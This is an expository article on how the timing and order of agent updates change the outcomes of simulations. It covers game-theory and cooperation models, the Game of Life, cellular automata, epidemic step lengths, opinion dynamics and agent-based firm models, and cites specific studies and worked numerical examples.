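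Simultaneous moves can also favour the wrong equilibrium even if they happen only some of the time. Suppose three players choose A or B and all receive the same payoff, which is also the potential:

| Players choosing B | Payoff to everyone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.5 |

The two equilibria are everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B. If players revise one at a time, leaving A takes two mistakes in a row, with payoff losses of 1 and then 9. Leaving B takes one mistake with a loss of 9.5, after which the other players gain by switching to A too. An escape becomes exponentially less likely as its total loss grows. The total is 10 for leaving A and 9.5 for leaving B, so with little noise the players spend most of their time at A.

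If any group of players may instead revise together, two players at A can switch to B at the same moment. Each expects to lose only 1, because each expects the other to stay. The third player then gains by joining them. Leaving A now requires a total expected loss of 2, while leaving B still requires 9.5, so the players spend most of their time at B, although A has the higher potential.

### How many results can different orders give?

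A simulation with N agents has N! possible fixed update orders, but many give the same result. If two agents don't influence each other and one updates directly after the other, swapping them changes nothing. Two orders therefore give the same result if they agree on which agent goes first in every pair where one influences the other. Macauley and Mortveit (2008), in *Cycle Equivalence of Graph Dynamical Systems*, use this to count the different results in sequential dynamical systems. In these systems, agents on a network update in a set order, and a map gives the state after a full round for each possible starting state.

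Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, so that A and C each interact only with B. There are six orders but at most four maps:

| Order | Between A and B | Between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | A first | B first |
| ACB or CAB | A first | C first |
| BAC or BCA | B first | B first |
| CBA | B first | C first |

Each update order puts an arrow on every link, pointing from the agent that acts earlier to the one that acts later. The arrows can never form a loop, because no agent can act before itself. Such a set of arrows is called an acyclic orientation, and reordering can produce at most as many maps as there are acyclic orientations. Four agents in a ring have 24 orders and 16 ways to draw the arrows, but two of those form a loop, so there are at most 14 maps. Some rules give all 14. If every agent influences every other, all N! orders can give different maps.

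A program that shuffles the agents each round therefore picks one of these maps at random each time. In the line of three, two of the maps have probability 1/3 each and the other two have probability 1/6 each.

Two update orders that give different maps can still have long-run cycles that match in number and length. Repeating ABC gives the sequence ABCABC..., and repeating BCA gives the same sequence without the first A. Macauley and Mortveit proved that moving the first agent to the end of the order preserves the number of cycles and their lengths. On a line, or any other network without loops, such shifts can lead from any map to any other. Every fixed order therefore has the same rest states and the same number of cycles of each length, whatever rules the agents follow, although a given starting state may lead to a different cycle or rest state when the order changes. For the ring of four,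 the 14 maps have at most three different combinations of cycle counts and lengths.

These counts make it possible to check every order in a small model. Mortveit and Pederson (2022) did so in *Attractor Stability in Finite Asynchronous Biological System Models* for a model of the lac operon, a group of genes that lets the bacterium *E. coli* digest lactose. The model's ten components can be updated in more than 3.6 million orders. The theory reduces these to 14,112 maps, and to 344 groups of orders whose cycles must match.

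They ran one order from each of the 344 groups, and every order had the same two rest states, with the genes on or off, as the one-line proof requires. In 263 groups, these were the only outcomes. The other 81 also had cycles of two, three or four rounds, which have no clear biological meaning and which earlier work had not found under synchronous updating. A modeller who tried only one order could easily have missed these cycles or mistaken them for a finding about bacteria.

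A second model, of cell development in the worm *C. elegans*, was more sensitive. With synchronous updating, it had a single cycle for each setting of its parameters. At one setting, 1,695 of the 5,312 groups of orders had two cycles, so the starting state determined the outcome. Goles reports a similar contrast between two models of cell division in yeast: 5,513 of 15,350 classes of update schedule gave a cycle in the fission yeast model, while no schedule gave one in the budding yeast model.

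### How long is a step?

Epidemic models usually describe events in continuous time, but many programs simulate them in discrete time steps. In the standard example, an infected person infects each susceptible neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate μ, after which they can catch the infection again. A program with steps of length Δt usually multiplies each rate by Δt and uses the result as the probability of that event in one step.

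Suppose a susceptible person has two infected neighbours and β × Δt = 0.5. In the stepwise program, the chance of escaping infection from both is 0.5 × 0.5, so the chance of infection is 0.75. In continuous time, if both neighbours stay infected, the chance of escaping over the same period is e^(−0.5) × e^(−0.5), or 0.37, so the chance of infection is 0.63. A programmer can correct this difference by replacing 0.5 with 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.39. A second error remains because a neighbour that recovers or falls ill during the step still counts in its old state until the step ends.

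*The limitations of discrete-time approaches to continuous-time contagion dynamics* (Fennell, Melnik and Gleeson, 2016) compares a million runs of each simulation method with an exact solution for ten people who are all in contact, with both rates set to 1. At time 3, every run with steps of length 1 had exactly nine people infected, whereas the exact solution spreads the probability over several values.

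This happens because both probabilities equal 1 at this step length. In each step, every infected person recovers and every susceptible person falls ill, so one case becomes nine, then one, then nine again. The copying pair has a similar two-step cycle, but the continuous model does not.

With steps of 0.1, the individual probabilities were off by less than 0.005, but the results still differed visibly from the exact solution. Fennell and colleagues attribute the difference to the simultaneous changes. Steps of 0.01 gave results close to the exact solution, but the million runs took 66 seconds. The event-driven Gillespie algorithm matched the exact solution and took under 6 seconds.

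Step length also affected a published comparison of theories. In 2008, Chakrabarti and colleagues tested their discrete-time theory of epidemics against continuous-time rivals, using synchronous simulations with steps of length 1 as the standard. Their theory, which shared the simulations' timing, came out ahead. Fennell and colleagues reran one of these tests in continuous time, on a random network of 1,000 people with four contacts each on average. At a high recovery rate, about 4% of people stayed infected, and one of the rival theories came closer to that figure than the discrete-time theory did. Fennell and colleagues concluded that the ranking should be reversed.

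They also found that the epidemic threshold, the lowest ratio of β to μ at which an infection persists, changed with the chance of recovery per step. On a network of 10,000 people, again with four contacts on average, the threshold was 0.25 when that chance was 0.1. It fell to 0.2 when recovery was certain within one step.

A calculation for a single pair of contacts gives a shift of the same size. If recovery always takes one full step, an infected person infects a given neighbour with probability β/μ, which is 0.2 at the lower threshold. In continuous time, recovery may come first, so the probability is β/(β + μ), which reaches 0.2 only when β/μ is 0.25. Once nobody is infected, nothing changes at any step length, but a long step makes an infection less likely to die out.

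### Taking turns doesn't always help

Recent theorems about opinion models show that taking turns does not always work better than updating simultaneously, although most of the examples so far might suggest that it does. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, each agent has a numerical opinion and listens only to agents whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of its own. In the original version, agents adopt the average of the opinions in range. If they all update together, they reach an exact rest state in finitely many steps, but if they take turns, they may only get closer and closer to one, as the averaging pair does.

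*Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (Koglin, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a choice by rank. An agent sorts the opinions in range, including its own, from largest to smallest and adopts the one at a certain position, such as the middle. The position may depend on how many agents are in range. In the one-at-a-time version, the program picks only agents whose opinion would change if they updated.

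Synchronous updating can keep opinions from ever settling. Suppose three agents have opinions 0, 1 and 2, and each listens to agents whose opinions are within 1 of its own. An agent with two opinions in range (its own included) adopts the larger, and an agent with three adopts the smallest. If they all update together, the first two agents swap opinions forever. If they take turns and the agent at 0 moves first, everyone ends up at 1. If the agent at 1 moves first, two agents end up permanently at 0 and one at 2.

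Another of their rules has the opposite result, where agents settle if they update together but may never settle if they update one at a time. An agent adopts the largest opinion in its range if there are up to four, including its own, the third largest if there are five, and the fifth largest if there are six. Suppose three agents start at 0, one at 1 and two at 2. If all six update together, they agree on 1 after two steps. If one of the agents at 0 updates alone instead, it has four opinions in range and adopts the largest, which is 1. It then has all six in range, and the fifth largest is 0, so it returns to 0 at its next update. If the program keeps picking this agent, it moves between 0 and 1 forever.

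A random order avoids this problem in principle. Koglin and colleagues proved that from any starting point, some sequence of at most (n − 1)(ℓ − 1) moves leads to rest, where n is the number of agents and ℓ is the number of different opinions. Random picks must eventually produce such a sequence, but this can take extremely long.

In one example, ten agents start with opinion 0, ten with opinion 1 and one with opinion 2. When an agent updates, it adopts the largest opinion in its range, or the smallest if all 21 agents are in range. The agent at 2 is out of range of the agents at 0, so an agent at 0 moves to 1 when it updates. An agent at 1 has every agent in range, so it moves to 0. The run can't end until one of these two groups is empty, but the larger group is always more likely to supply the next agent to move, which tends to bring both groups back towards ten.

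The random walk in their proof implies an average of about 556,000 moves before either group empties. If the program instead moved the ten agents at 0 one after another, and then the agent at 2, everyone would agree after 11 moves. The average wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. Most runs that a researcher stopped after 100,000 moves would still show what looks like permanent disagreement. (With synchronous updating, the two groups swap forever, so neither scheme is much use.)

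Koglin and colleagues also identified a class of rules that always settle. When one more agent comes into range, the position an agent picks in the ordered list of opinions must either stay the same or move along by one place. Rules that pick the median, largest, smallest or third largest opinion all qualify. If n agents update together, they come to rest within n − 1 steps. If they take turns in any order, they make at most on the order of n²ℓ² moves. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because one synchronous step can contain up to n moves.

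Even for these rules, both schemes can be guaranteed to settle but still settle on different results. Suppose three agents again start at 0, 1 and 2, and each adopts the largest opinion in range. If they update together, they all reach 2 after two steps. If they take turns and the middle agent moves first, it moves to 2, so the agent at 0 has nobody in range and stays at 0.

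## When does one-at-a-time updating lower cooperation, and when does it raise it?

In the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, updating players one at a time tends to lower cooperation if they always copy their best-scoring neighbour, and tends to raise it if they often copy someone else. If they copy only neighbours who are doing better, and do so cautiously, timing makes almost no difference. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May tried several copying rules in 1994, but they presented the results mainly as pictures of the grid, so the size of the effect was hard to judge until later studies measured it.

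### How strictly players copy the best

In *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Grilo and Correia (2007) placed 6,400 players on an 80 by 80 grid, where each played its eight neighbours but not itself. They tried ten values of the temptation b, from 1.02 to 1.7, and lowered the synchrony rate α from 1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. They averaged 30 runs for each combination and kept the average number of updates per player the same at every α.

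They also varied how strictly players copy the best, using a parameter m. Each player looks at its own average payoff G and those of its neighbours, and raises each of them to the power m:

```
chance of cooperating next = sum of G^m over cooperators
                             / sum of G^m over all nine players
```

Suppose one neighbour has a payoff of 1 and another 0.8. At m = 1, the player favours the first over the second by 1.25 to 1. At m = 10 the ratio is about 9 to 1, and at m = 100 it is nearly 5 billion to 1. An infinite m gives Nowak and May's rule of always copying the best.

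As α fell, cooperation tended to fall when m was high, as Huberman and Glance would have expected, but tended to rise when m was low. The rise surprised Grilo and Correia, who had first run only m = 1, 10, 100 and infinity. They then added four values between 1 and 10, and the results confirmed the pattern.

The pattern also depended on who was connected to whom. Grilo and Correia replaced some of the grid's links with links between random pairs of players. The more links they replaced, the higher m could be before asynchrony stopped helping cooperators. When every link was random, cooperation fell with α only under the strictest copying at b = 1.02.

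Grilo and Correia's follow-up, *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, added scale-free networks, where a few players have very many links. Lowering α increased cooperation in the great majority of their simulations. They argue that earlier studies found the opposite because those studies used only the strictest copying rule, and that real people make mistakes about whom to copy. That is a reasonable argument against treating strict copying as the normal case. The majority is weaker evidence, since six of their eight values of m were 10 or below.

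They also checked whether it matters that α picks players at random. In a periodic version, every player updated once every two, five or ten steps, starting at a random point in the cycle. On networks built from a grid, their summary figures imply that cooperation differed from the synchronous result by about 0.15 on average with random picks and 0.14 with periodic ones. (This compares each scheme with synchronous updating, so it doesn't directly show that the two agree with each other.)

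### Gradual and sudden changes

In the 2007 experiments, lowering α by 0.1 usually changed the share of cooperators by less than 0.1, and most changes went steadily in one direction. The clearest exception was at m = 8 and b = 1.35, where cooperation first fell and then recovered as α decreased. Cooperation was 0.231 below the synchronous level (α = 1) at α = 0.5 but differed from it by only 0.022 at α = 0.1, so a researcher who compared only the two extremes would have concluded that timing hardly mattered.

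With the strictest copying, there were larger jumps at b = 1.15, 1.35 and 1.61. These values lie just above 8/7, 8/6 and 8/5, where a defector with seven, six or five cooperating neighbours begins to outscore a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. Near these thresholds, a small change in payoffs determines whether cooperators or defectors can spread, so it makes sense that timing matters more there.

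The most abrupt change is the collapse of cooperation that Saif and Gade found under strict copying when α drops below about 0.87. Across most of the range below this threshold, the grid reached universal defection about as quickly as with one-at-a-time updating, so almost the whole effect of asynchrony was present once about 13% of players missed their turn.

Saif and Gade also found hysteresis, meaning the level of cooperation depended on whether α was rising or falling. Cooperation normally can't return once every player defects, so they kept at least 0.05% of players cooperating and moved α up and down in steps of 0.005. The difference between cooperation levels when α was rising and when it was falling shrank when they spent longer at each step. Near the threshold, a run's earlier states can therefore affect its level of cooperation for a long time, so two researchers using the same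 α could report different levels.

### Why the copying rule matters so much

In *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, Grilo and Correia compared their rule with the replicator rule. Under the replicator rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and copies it only if the neighbour is doing better, with a probability equal to the difference in their average payoffs divided by b.

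Sensitivity to timing here is the standard deviation of cooperation across the ten values of α, summed over eleven values of b. On a grid with 10% of its links rewired, this sum was 0.314 for strict copying and 0.014 for the replicator rule. The difference between the two rules was qualitatively the same on other networks.

They then altered the rules piece by piece:

- When replicator players could sometimes copy a worse-off neighbour, they became sensitive to timing.
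- When players using the weighted rule could switch only if the other strategy had the greater total weight around them, sensitivity fell sharply for m below 10.
- When replicator players sought out their best neighbour and responded strongly to small differences in payoff, sensitivity rose to 0.312, almost the same as for strict copying.
- When players using the weighted rule considered only about a tenth of their neighbours, sensitivity roughly halved.

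So timing matters both when players copy the best very strictly and when they often copy worse-off players. Under the original weighted rule, the game was slightly less sensitive to timing with a little noise than with strict copying, but its sensitivity grew as m fell below 10. Grilo and Correia wrote that they did not know why.

Whether one-at-a-time updating lowers or raises cooperation may depend partly on how often players change strategy. On a straight front between cooperators and defectors, with b = 1.3 and no self-play, a defector has an average payoff of 0.49, and the three cooperators facing it have 0.625 each. Under the replicator rule, the defector picks one of these cooperators with probability 3/8 and then copies it with probability 0.106, so it switches in about 4% of steps. Two given defectors on the front both switch in less than 0.2% of steps. Neighbours therefore rarely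 change together even when the program updates all players at once, and the run looks much like one in which players update in turn.

Under the weighted rule with m = 1, the same defector switches to cooperation with probability 0.56. If all players update together, many neighbours now change at once and may swap strategies, like the copying pair from the first section. When only one player updates, the neighbour it copies stays the same, so both end up with the same strategy. Noisy copying should therefore build clusters more easily when players take turns, and clusters protect cooperators on a grid. This would explain why one-at-a-time updating raises cooperation at low m, although none of these studies tested this directly.

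Moyano and Sánchez (2008) measured how often players switched strategies in *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, a study where update timing barely mattered. Learning rules competed on a grid of 10,000 players with four neighbours each, and a player that copied a neighbour's strategy also copied that neighbour's learning rule. The replicator rule usually spread at the expense of both strict copying and copying in proportion to payoff. Players using the replicator rule switched least often, in some cases ten times less often than the others, and players using proportional copying switched most often.

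Moyano and Sánchez then reran some examples with one random player updating at a time and got qualitatively the same outcome. The differences were largest when strict and proportional copiers shared a grid and could not change their learning rule. That setup did not include the rule that is least sensitive to timing.

In a variant that Roca and colleagues call the multiple replicator rule, a player checks all its neighbours, so the same defector would switch about 28% of the time. Yet they found very similar results under both kinds of updating, so switching rates can't be the whole explanation. Never copying a neighbour who is doing worse seems, by itself, to make the results somewhat less sensitive to the kind of updating.

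### Stag hunts and snowdrifts

Roca and colleagues looked beyond the prisoner's dilemma. They fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, and varied the other two payoffs over 1,681 combinations. Each combination had 10,000 players and 100 runs. The combinations included two other well-known games:

- In a stag hunt, the best reply is to do what the other player does. Both players do best if both cooperate, but a lone cooperator does worse than a pair of defectors.
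- In a snowdrift game, the best reply is the opposite of what the other player does. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

Timing made little difference in most of these games. With the replicator rule, even the way cooperation changed over time was almost the same when time was counted in updates per player. With strict copying, the main differences were in snowdrift games where a cooperator earned less than about 0.3 against a defector and a defector earned more than about 1.67 against a cooperator. Huberman and Glance's game lies at the edge of this region, because a cooperator in it earns exactly 0 against a defector.

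This seems to contradict Grilo and Correia, who found that timing often mattered, but the two groups sampled different games. Roca and colleagues covered a wider set, in which most prisoner's dilemmas end in universal defection whatever the timing. Grilo and Correia stayed on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, where cooperators have a better chance. The two groups agree about the replicator rule, and Roca and colleagues also saw some differences with proportional copying.

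Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, also covered a wide range of payoffs and found "surprisingly little" difference between the two kinds of updating. One-at-a-time updating smoothed abrupt changes and tended to reduce cooperation slightly. Hauert ran a grid of 51 by 51 players for only 48 generations, and Roca and colleagues object that grids of this size need well over a thousand generations to settle under noisy rules. Their own runs lasted 10,000 generations and still showed little effect of timing in most games, so short runs can't explain Hauert's result.

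In snowdrift games, a grid can either raise or lower cooperation compared with a population in which everyone meets everyone. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, explain why clustering can lower it. A player next to a cluster of cooperators sees a larger share of cooperators around it than there is in the whole population. In a stag hunt, this encourages the player to cooperate, but in a snowdrift game it does better by defecting, which breaks up the cluster.

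The copying rule determines the temptation at which a grid switches from raising cooperation to lowering it. In a common version of the snowdrift game, the temptation T varies from 1 to 2, and a cooperator who meets a defector earns 2 − T. A grid raises cooperation for T up to about 1.7 under strict copying, but only up to about 1.15 under the replicator rule.

Update timing can also determine whether a grid raises or lowers cooperation. EvoLudo, an online collection of evolutionary simulations, includes one in which each player has a probability of cooperating, which offspring inherit with small changes. With synchronous updating, the average probability settles at about 10% on a grid, compared with 30% in a mixed population with the same payoffs. With one-at-a-time updating, according to EvoLudo, the grid reaches a higher average than the mixed population. EvoLudo's snapshot of this run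 shows only 20% because it was taken while cooperation was still rising. There is no final figure, so the example is weaker evidence for the size of the reversal than for its possibility.

### When two defectors must switch together

Cooperation sometimes benefits agents only if several neighbours adopt it in the same step. This happens at the straight front in Nowak and May's game, where a whole row can switch to cooperation together, but an agent that switches alone goes back to defecting. The same is true in two other models, although their agents don't copy their best-scoring neighbour.

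Wu and Rong (2014), in *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma*, gave players an aspiration level, a payoff below which they are likely to change strategy. Each player has four neighbours. A cooperator gives up some payoff to help each neighbour, and the neighbour always gains 1 more than the cooperator gives up.

Suppose the benefit is 1.1, the cost is 0.1, and players want at least 2 points in total. In a large block of defectors, everyone earns 0 and is dissatisfied. If they all switch together, those inside the block earn 4 each and stay cooperators. If only one switches, it earns −0.4. A cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours to be satisfied, but a defector needs only two, so some of the lone cooperator's neighbours may settle into defecting before three have joined it.

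In Wu and Rong's simulations on a 201 by 201 grid of players, medium aspirations raised cooperation under synchronous updating, in some cases to 100% when the benefit was 1.1. Under one-at-a-time updating, medium aspirations produced the lowest cooperation, and cooperation stayed below 50% at every aspiration level between 0 and 1 per neighbour.

Adding extortion as a third strategy removed this disagreement, and medium aspirations then raised cooperation under both schemes. An extortioner takes the larger share of the gains when it meets a cooperator but earns nothing from another extortioner. With a benefit of 1.2 and a cost of 0.2, it earns 1.05 from each cooperator, who earns 0.7. Cooperators and extortioners tended to alternate like the squares of a chessboard, which left few large blocks of dissatisfied players to switch together.

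Wardil and da Silva (2010), in *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations*, removed the grid, so everyone plays everyone. A player can cooperate with some opponents and defect against others. From time to time, a player compares its total payoff with that of a random opponent. If the opponent's is higher, the player may copy the move that the opponent uses against it and apply that move in the relationship that gives it the lowest payoff.

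Cooperating with a defector gives a player the lowest payoff, and mutual defection gives the second lowest. If only one of two mutual defectors starts cooperating, the relationship becomes that player's worst, so it is the first candidate for a return to defection. If both start cooperating in the same step, the relationship becomes mutual cooperation, which the rule never destroys. Players who update one at a time can't switch together, so they can't gain cooperative pairs beyond those they had at the start.

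When each player began by cooperating with a random half of its opponents, a quarter of the pairs were cooperative at the start. Cooperation ended near 25% with one-at-a-time updating and at 100% with synchronous updating. The size of the temptation did not affect either result.

But the rise under synchronous updating was very slow. Cooperation first fell towards the same 25%, then rose as the rare joint switches accumulated. Wardil and da Silva used 40 players for the full synchronous run because larger populations took far too long, and they expect no rise in an infinite population. A researcher who stopped a large run early would have concluded that both schemes give the same result.

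### Birth before death, or death before birth

Even when players update one at a time, the order of events within an update can determine whether cooperation spreads. In death–birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to win it. In birth–death updating, the program first picks a parent from the whole population, again favouring higher payoffs, and the parent's offspring replaces a random neighbour of the parent.

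Here, b is the benefit that a cooperator gives each neighbour, rather than the temptation to defect as before. The cooperator's cost per neighbour is c, and everyone has k neighbours. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006 that death–birth updating favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k, while birth–death updating doesn't favour it however large the benefit is. These results assume a large population and weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence who reproduces.

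The reason is who competes with whom. Offspring live next to their parents, so cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours. Under weak selection, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a defector has.

- Under death–birth updating, a cooperator and a defector next to the empty place compete for it. The cooperator receives an extra b from its additional cooperating neighbour and pays ck in costs, so it is ahead if b > ck.
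- Under birth–death updating, a cooperator and a defector that live next to each other compete to replace one another. The cooperator still receives the extra b, but it also gives b to its rival. The two benefits cancel, which leaves the cooperator behind by ck.

With four neighbours, a cooperator's help must therefore be worth more than four times its cost under death–birth updating, and with eight neighbours more than eight times. If the player being updated also competes to keep its own place, the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed the number of neighbours plus two. Roca and colleagues quote formulas that lead to both thresholds, but they swap the two rules' labels. They also quote a formula for a rule in which a player compares itself with one random neighbour. Under weak selection on a random network, this rule never favours cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

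A paper that reports only "asynchronous updating" could be using any of these rules. They all update one agent at a time, but switching from one rule to another can reverse the conclusion about cooperation.

### Predicting the direction

Before running a model, a researcher can get some idea of the effect by checking how often its rules would make neighbours change in the same step, and whether an agent that switches to cooperation alone can survive.

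| Feature of the model | Likely effect of updating one at a time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Players copy the best strictly, and cooperators advance only as a row | Lowers cooperation, sometimes to zero | Saif and Gade |
| Mutual defectors benefit from cooperating only if they switch together | Lowers cooperation | Wu and Rong; Wardil and da Silva |
| Players often copy neighbours who are doing worse | Usually raises cooperation | Grilo and Correia |
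| Players switch rarely, and only to copy someone doing better | Little or none | Roca and colleagues; Grilo and Correia |

The last row is the best supported, because two groups independently found the same result with different games and networks. The third row is less certain, since it comes mostly from one group's weighted rule and has no tested explanation. A model can have features from more than one row. At m = 8, players copy the best fairly strictly but still make mistakes, which may be why cooperation at b = 1.35 first fell and then recovered as fewer players updated together.

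## Which other simulation results change with the order in which agents act?

Update order also changes results in models of markets, firms, opinions and epidemics, but the size of the effect varies widely. Changing the update schedule can drive the agents extinct in one population model, but makes hardly any difference in Schelling's model of segregation. Large effects tend to arise where agents compete for something scarce, where some agents act more often than others, or where the system is already close to a threshold.

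### The Game of Life

In John Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, each cell on a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a live cell stays alive if two or three are. In the original version all cells update together, and a random starting grid usually settles into a sparse scatter of small patterns, some still and some blinking.

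In 1994, Hugues Bersini and Vincent Detours updated the cells one at a time and got dense, maze-like patterns called labyrinths. The labyrinths eventually stopped changing, so they concluded that asynchrony makes the model more stable. But their grids had at most 20 by 20 cells, and Fatès reports that later work traced the stability to this small size. The labyrinths keep changing on large grids.

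The simplest blinking pattern, the blinker, is a row of three live cells. If all cells update together, the two end cells die because each has only one live neighbour. The cells directly above and below the middle have three live neighbours and come alive, so the row turns upright, then turns back on the next step. If cells update one at a time in random order, each of these four cells is equally likely to change first. If an end cell changes first, it dies and the other two die after it. If the cell above or below the middle changes first, it comes alive, all four live cells have enough neighbours to survive, and the pattern starts to grow. The blinker therefore has an even chance of vanishing straight away.

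Blok and Bergersen (1999), in *Synchronous versus asynchronous updating in the "game of Life"*, updated a random fraction of the cells in each step. They found a threshold when this fraction, the synchrony rate, was about 0.908. Above it the grid settles into sparse, frozen patterns, and below it labyrinths appear and become denser as the rate falls. Fatès (2010), in *Does Life resist asynchrony?*, put the threshold at 0.911 and attributed the small difference to how long runs near the threshold take to settle. Labyrinths therefore appear in Life once about 9% of cells miss each update, while cooperation at b = 1.83 collapses once about 13% of players do.

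A calculation that ignores where the cells are cannot reproduce this effect. If the program scattered the live cells at random before every step, the grid could settle at the same densities at any synchrony rate. The labyrinths depend on how live cells cluster, and they need regular connections to spread. In *Perturbing the Topology of the Game of Life Increases its Robustness*, Fatès and Morvan made each cell permanently ignore some of its neighbours. With about 10% of the links missing, the final density no longer depended on the synchrony rate.

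They also placed small patterns on an empty grid, with half the cells updating in each step. A full three-by-three block grew into a labyrinth in 41% of runs when all links were present, but in only 1.3% when 6% were missing.

Two schemes that both update one cell at a time can also give different results. *Nonsynchronous updating in the multiverse of cellular automata* (Reia and Kinouchi, 2015) compares random draws with a fixed line-by-line order. In Life the difference was small, with 44% of cells alive under random draws and 41% under the fixed order. It was much larger under another rule, in which a dead cell comes alive with four, six, seven or eight live neighbours and a live cell survives with two to five. The table gives the share of live cells at the end of runs on a 100 by 50 grid.

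| Share alive at the start | All together | One at a time, random draws | One at a time, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 68% | 14% |
| 62% | 49% | 68% | 68% |

From the 20% start, the fixed order gives nearly the same density as synchronous updating, while random draws give a density more than four times as high. A researcher who tried only one of the asynchronous schemes could conclude that timing hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on the scheme.

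Reia and Kinouchi's main result, however, is that timing did not change the overall pattern. They ran 3,501 rules and calculated for each one how fast empty space should advance into an area of live cells. Under all three schemes, this speed separated the rules under which live cells died out from those under which they stayed dense, and the boundary was at about the same speed.

### Simple rules in a row

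The 256 elementary cellular automata are simple enough to test exhaustively. Many are mirror images of each other, or the same rule with 0 and 1 exchanged, which leaves 88 distinct rules. In *An Experimental Study of Robustness to Asynchronism for Elementary Cellular Automata*, Fatès and Morvan ran these on rings of 50 cells at synchrony rates from 0.2 to 1 and measured the share of cells in state 1.

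Fatès's survey sorts the rules into four groups by how the share of 1s changed as the synchrony rate fell. In one group the share changed smoothly, and in another it jumped as soon as a few cells missed their updates. In a third its behavior changed at a lower threshold of synchrony, and in the last it varied irregularly. A rule's behavior under synchronous updating did not predict its group. Some rules became less stable as updating became less synchronous, so Bersini and Detours's conclusion doesn't hold in general, even for very simple systems. The test can also miss effects, because a pattern can change while the share of 1s stays the same.

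Rule 50 is one of those with a threshold. A cell that is on always switches off, and a cell that is off switches on if either neighbour is on. When all cells update together, a lone "on" cell switches off just as both its neighbours switch on, so the activity spreads. When cells update one at a time, the lone cell has a one-in-three chance of switching off before either neighbour switches on. If that happens, no cell can switch on again.

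Fatès found such thresholds in nine elementary rules. In three of them, the threshold disappears if every cell updates at every time step but sometimes fails to receive a neighbour's new state. Skipped updates can therefore have a different effect from failed communication, although both leave cells out of sync with their neighbours.

Under some rules, two runs that start from different states but update the same cells in the same sequence soon become identical. What happens after that depends on the random numbers that pick the cells, not on the starting state. A researcher who varied the starting state but reused the same random numbers would see very consistent results and could mistake them for robustness.

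### One turn each, or one turn on average

Modellers of social systems rarely update all agents at once, so they usually choose between shuffling the agents, which gives each one turn per period, and drawing them independently at random. *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems* (Axtell, 2000) compares the two, calling shuffling "uniform activation" and independent draws "random activation".

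The largest difference appeared in a model of how firms form. Workers decide how hard to work and whether to stay, join another firm or start their own. In data on US firms, growth rates vary less among large firms than among small ones, and random activation reproduced this almost exactly. The standard deviation of growth rates was proportional to firm size to the power of about −1/6, so growth rates varied half as much among firms with 64 times as many workers. Uniform activation reversed the sign of the exponent, so growth rates varied twice as much among the larger firms.

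Axtell attributes the reversal to the way large firms decline. Once a few workers find better jobs, those who remain have more reason to leave. Under uniform activation, every worker reconsiders whether to stay in the same period, so the firm shrinks quickly. Under random activation, more than a third of the workers don't reconsider in a given period, so the departures take longer.

The comparison is imperfect because the uniform version repositioned only half of the agents in the list between periods. Some workers therefore kept acting right after the same colleague, which Axtell warns can create correlations unrelated to the agents' rules. This leftover order could explain part of the reversal.

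Axtell also reports that many aggregate results are indistinguishable under the two regimes. Activation order had an intermediate effect when researchers tried to reproduce Robert Axelrod's model of cultural transmission inside Sugarscape, the foraging model. The two programs gave results that were qualitatively similar but statistically distinguishable. The researchers got a quantitative match only after they switched Sugarscape from uniform to random activation.

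Radax and Rengs found even less difference in Schelling's segregation model. They ran it 100 times under each regime at every level of tolerance, from households that accept no neighbours of the other colour to those that accept eight. The number of moves and the share of same-coloured neighbours hardly differed between regimes. Small differences appeared only among fairly tolerant households that could move no further than an adjacent site.

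In Joshua Epstein's demographic prisoner's dilemma, agents wander around a grid and play against those they meet. Successful agents have offspring and unsuccessful ones die. Radax and Rengs compared uniform with random activation in this model. They also compared activation by agent, in which an agent carries out all its rules in one turn, with activation by rule.

| Setting | Effect of changing the schedule |
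|---|---|
| No maximum age, mutual cooperation pays 5 | Similar numbers of cooperators and defectors |
| Maximum age of 100 periods | Clear differences when each agent carries out all its rules in one turn |
| Maximum age, mutual cooperation pays 2 | Larger differences, whichever way the rules are grouped |
| Maximum age, mutual cooperation pays 1 | Extinction in almost all runs after either kind of change |
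| Maximum age, payoff back to 5, 50% mutation | Much less sensitivity |

Radax and Rengs conclude that timing matters more as models become more complex, and they attribute the drop in sensitivity in the last row to the amount of noise that mutation adds. Their experiments fit at least as well with the explanation that timing matters most when a population is barely surviving. The third and fourth settings add no new rules and only make cooperation less rewarding, which brings the population closer to extinction. The last setting restores the higher payoff, which could also explain why sensitivity falls.

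### First access to something scarce

Agents that act early can take what later agents need. In *Two Modes of Scheduling in a Simple Economic Agent-Based Model*, Wolf, Fürst and colleagues simulate 100 firms that buy supplies from one another and then produce goods. When the firms always bought in the same order, only the last firms to buy fell short of their production targets. When the program shuffled the order before each round of buying, the shortfalls were spread across all the firms. Wolf and colleagues had deliberately made supplies scarce, and they note that the order would not have mattered otherwise.

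Suppose ten firms each need one unit of a material per period, but only eight units are available. Under a fixed order, the same two firms always go without, while if the order is shuffled every period, each firm goes without one period in five on average. Eight firms get a unit either way, so total production is the same, and a researcher who looked only at the total would find no effect.

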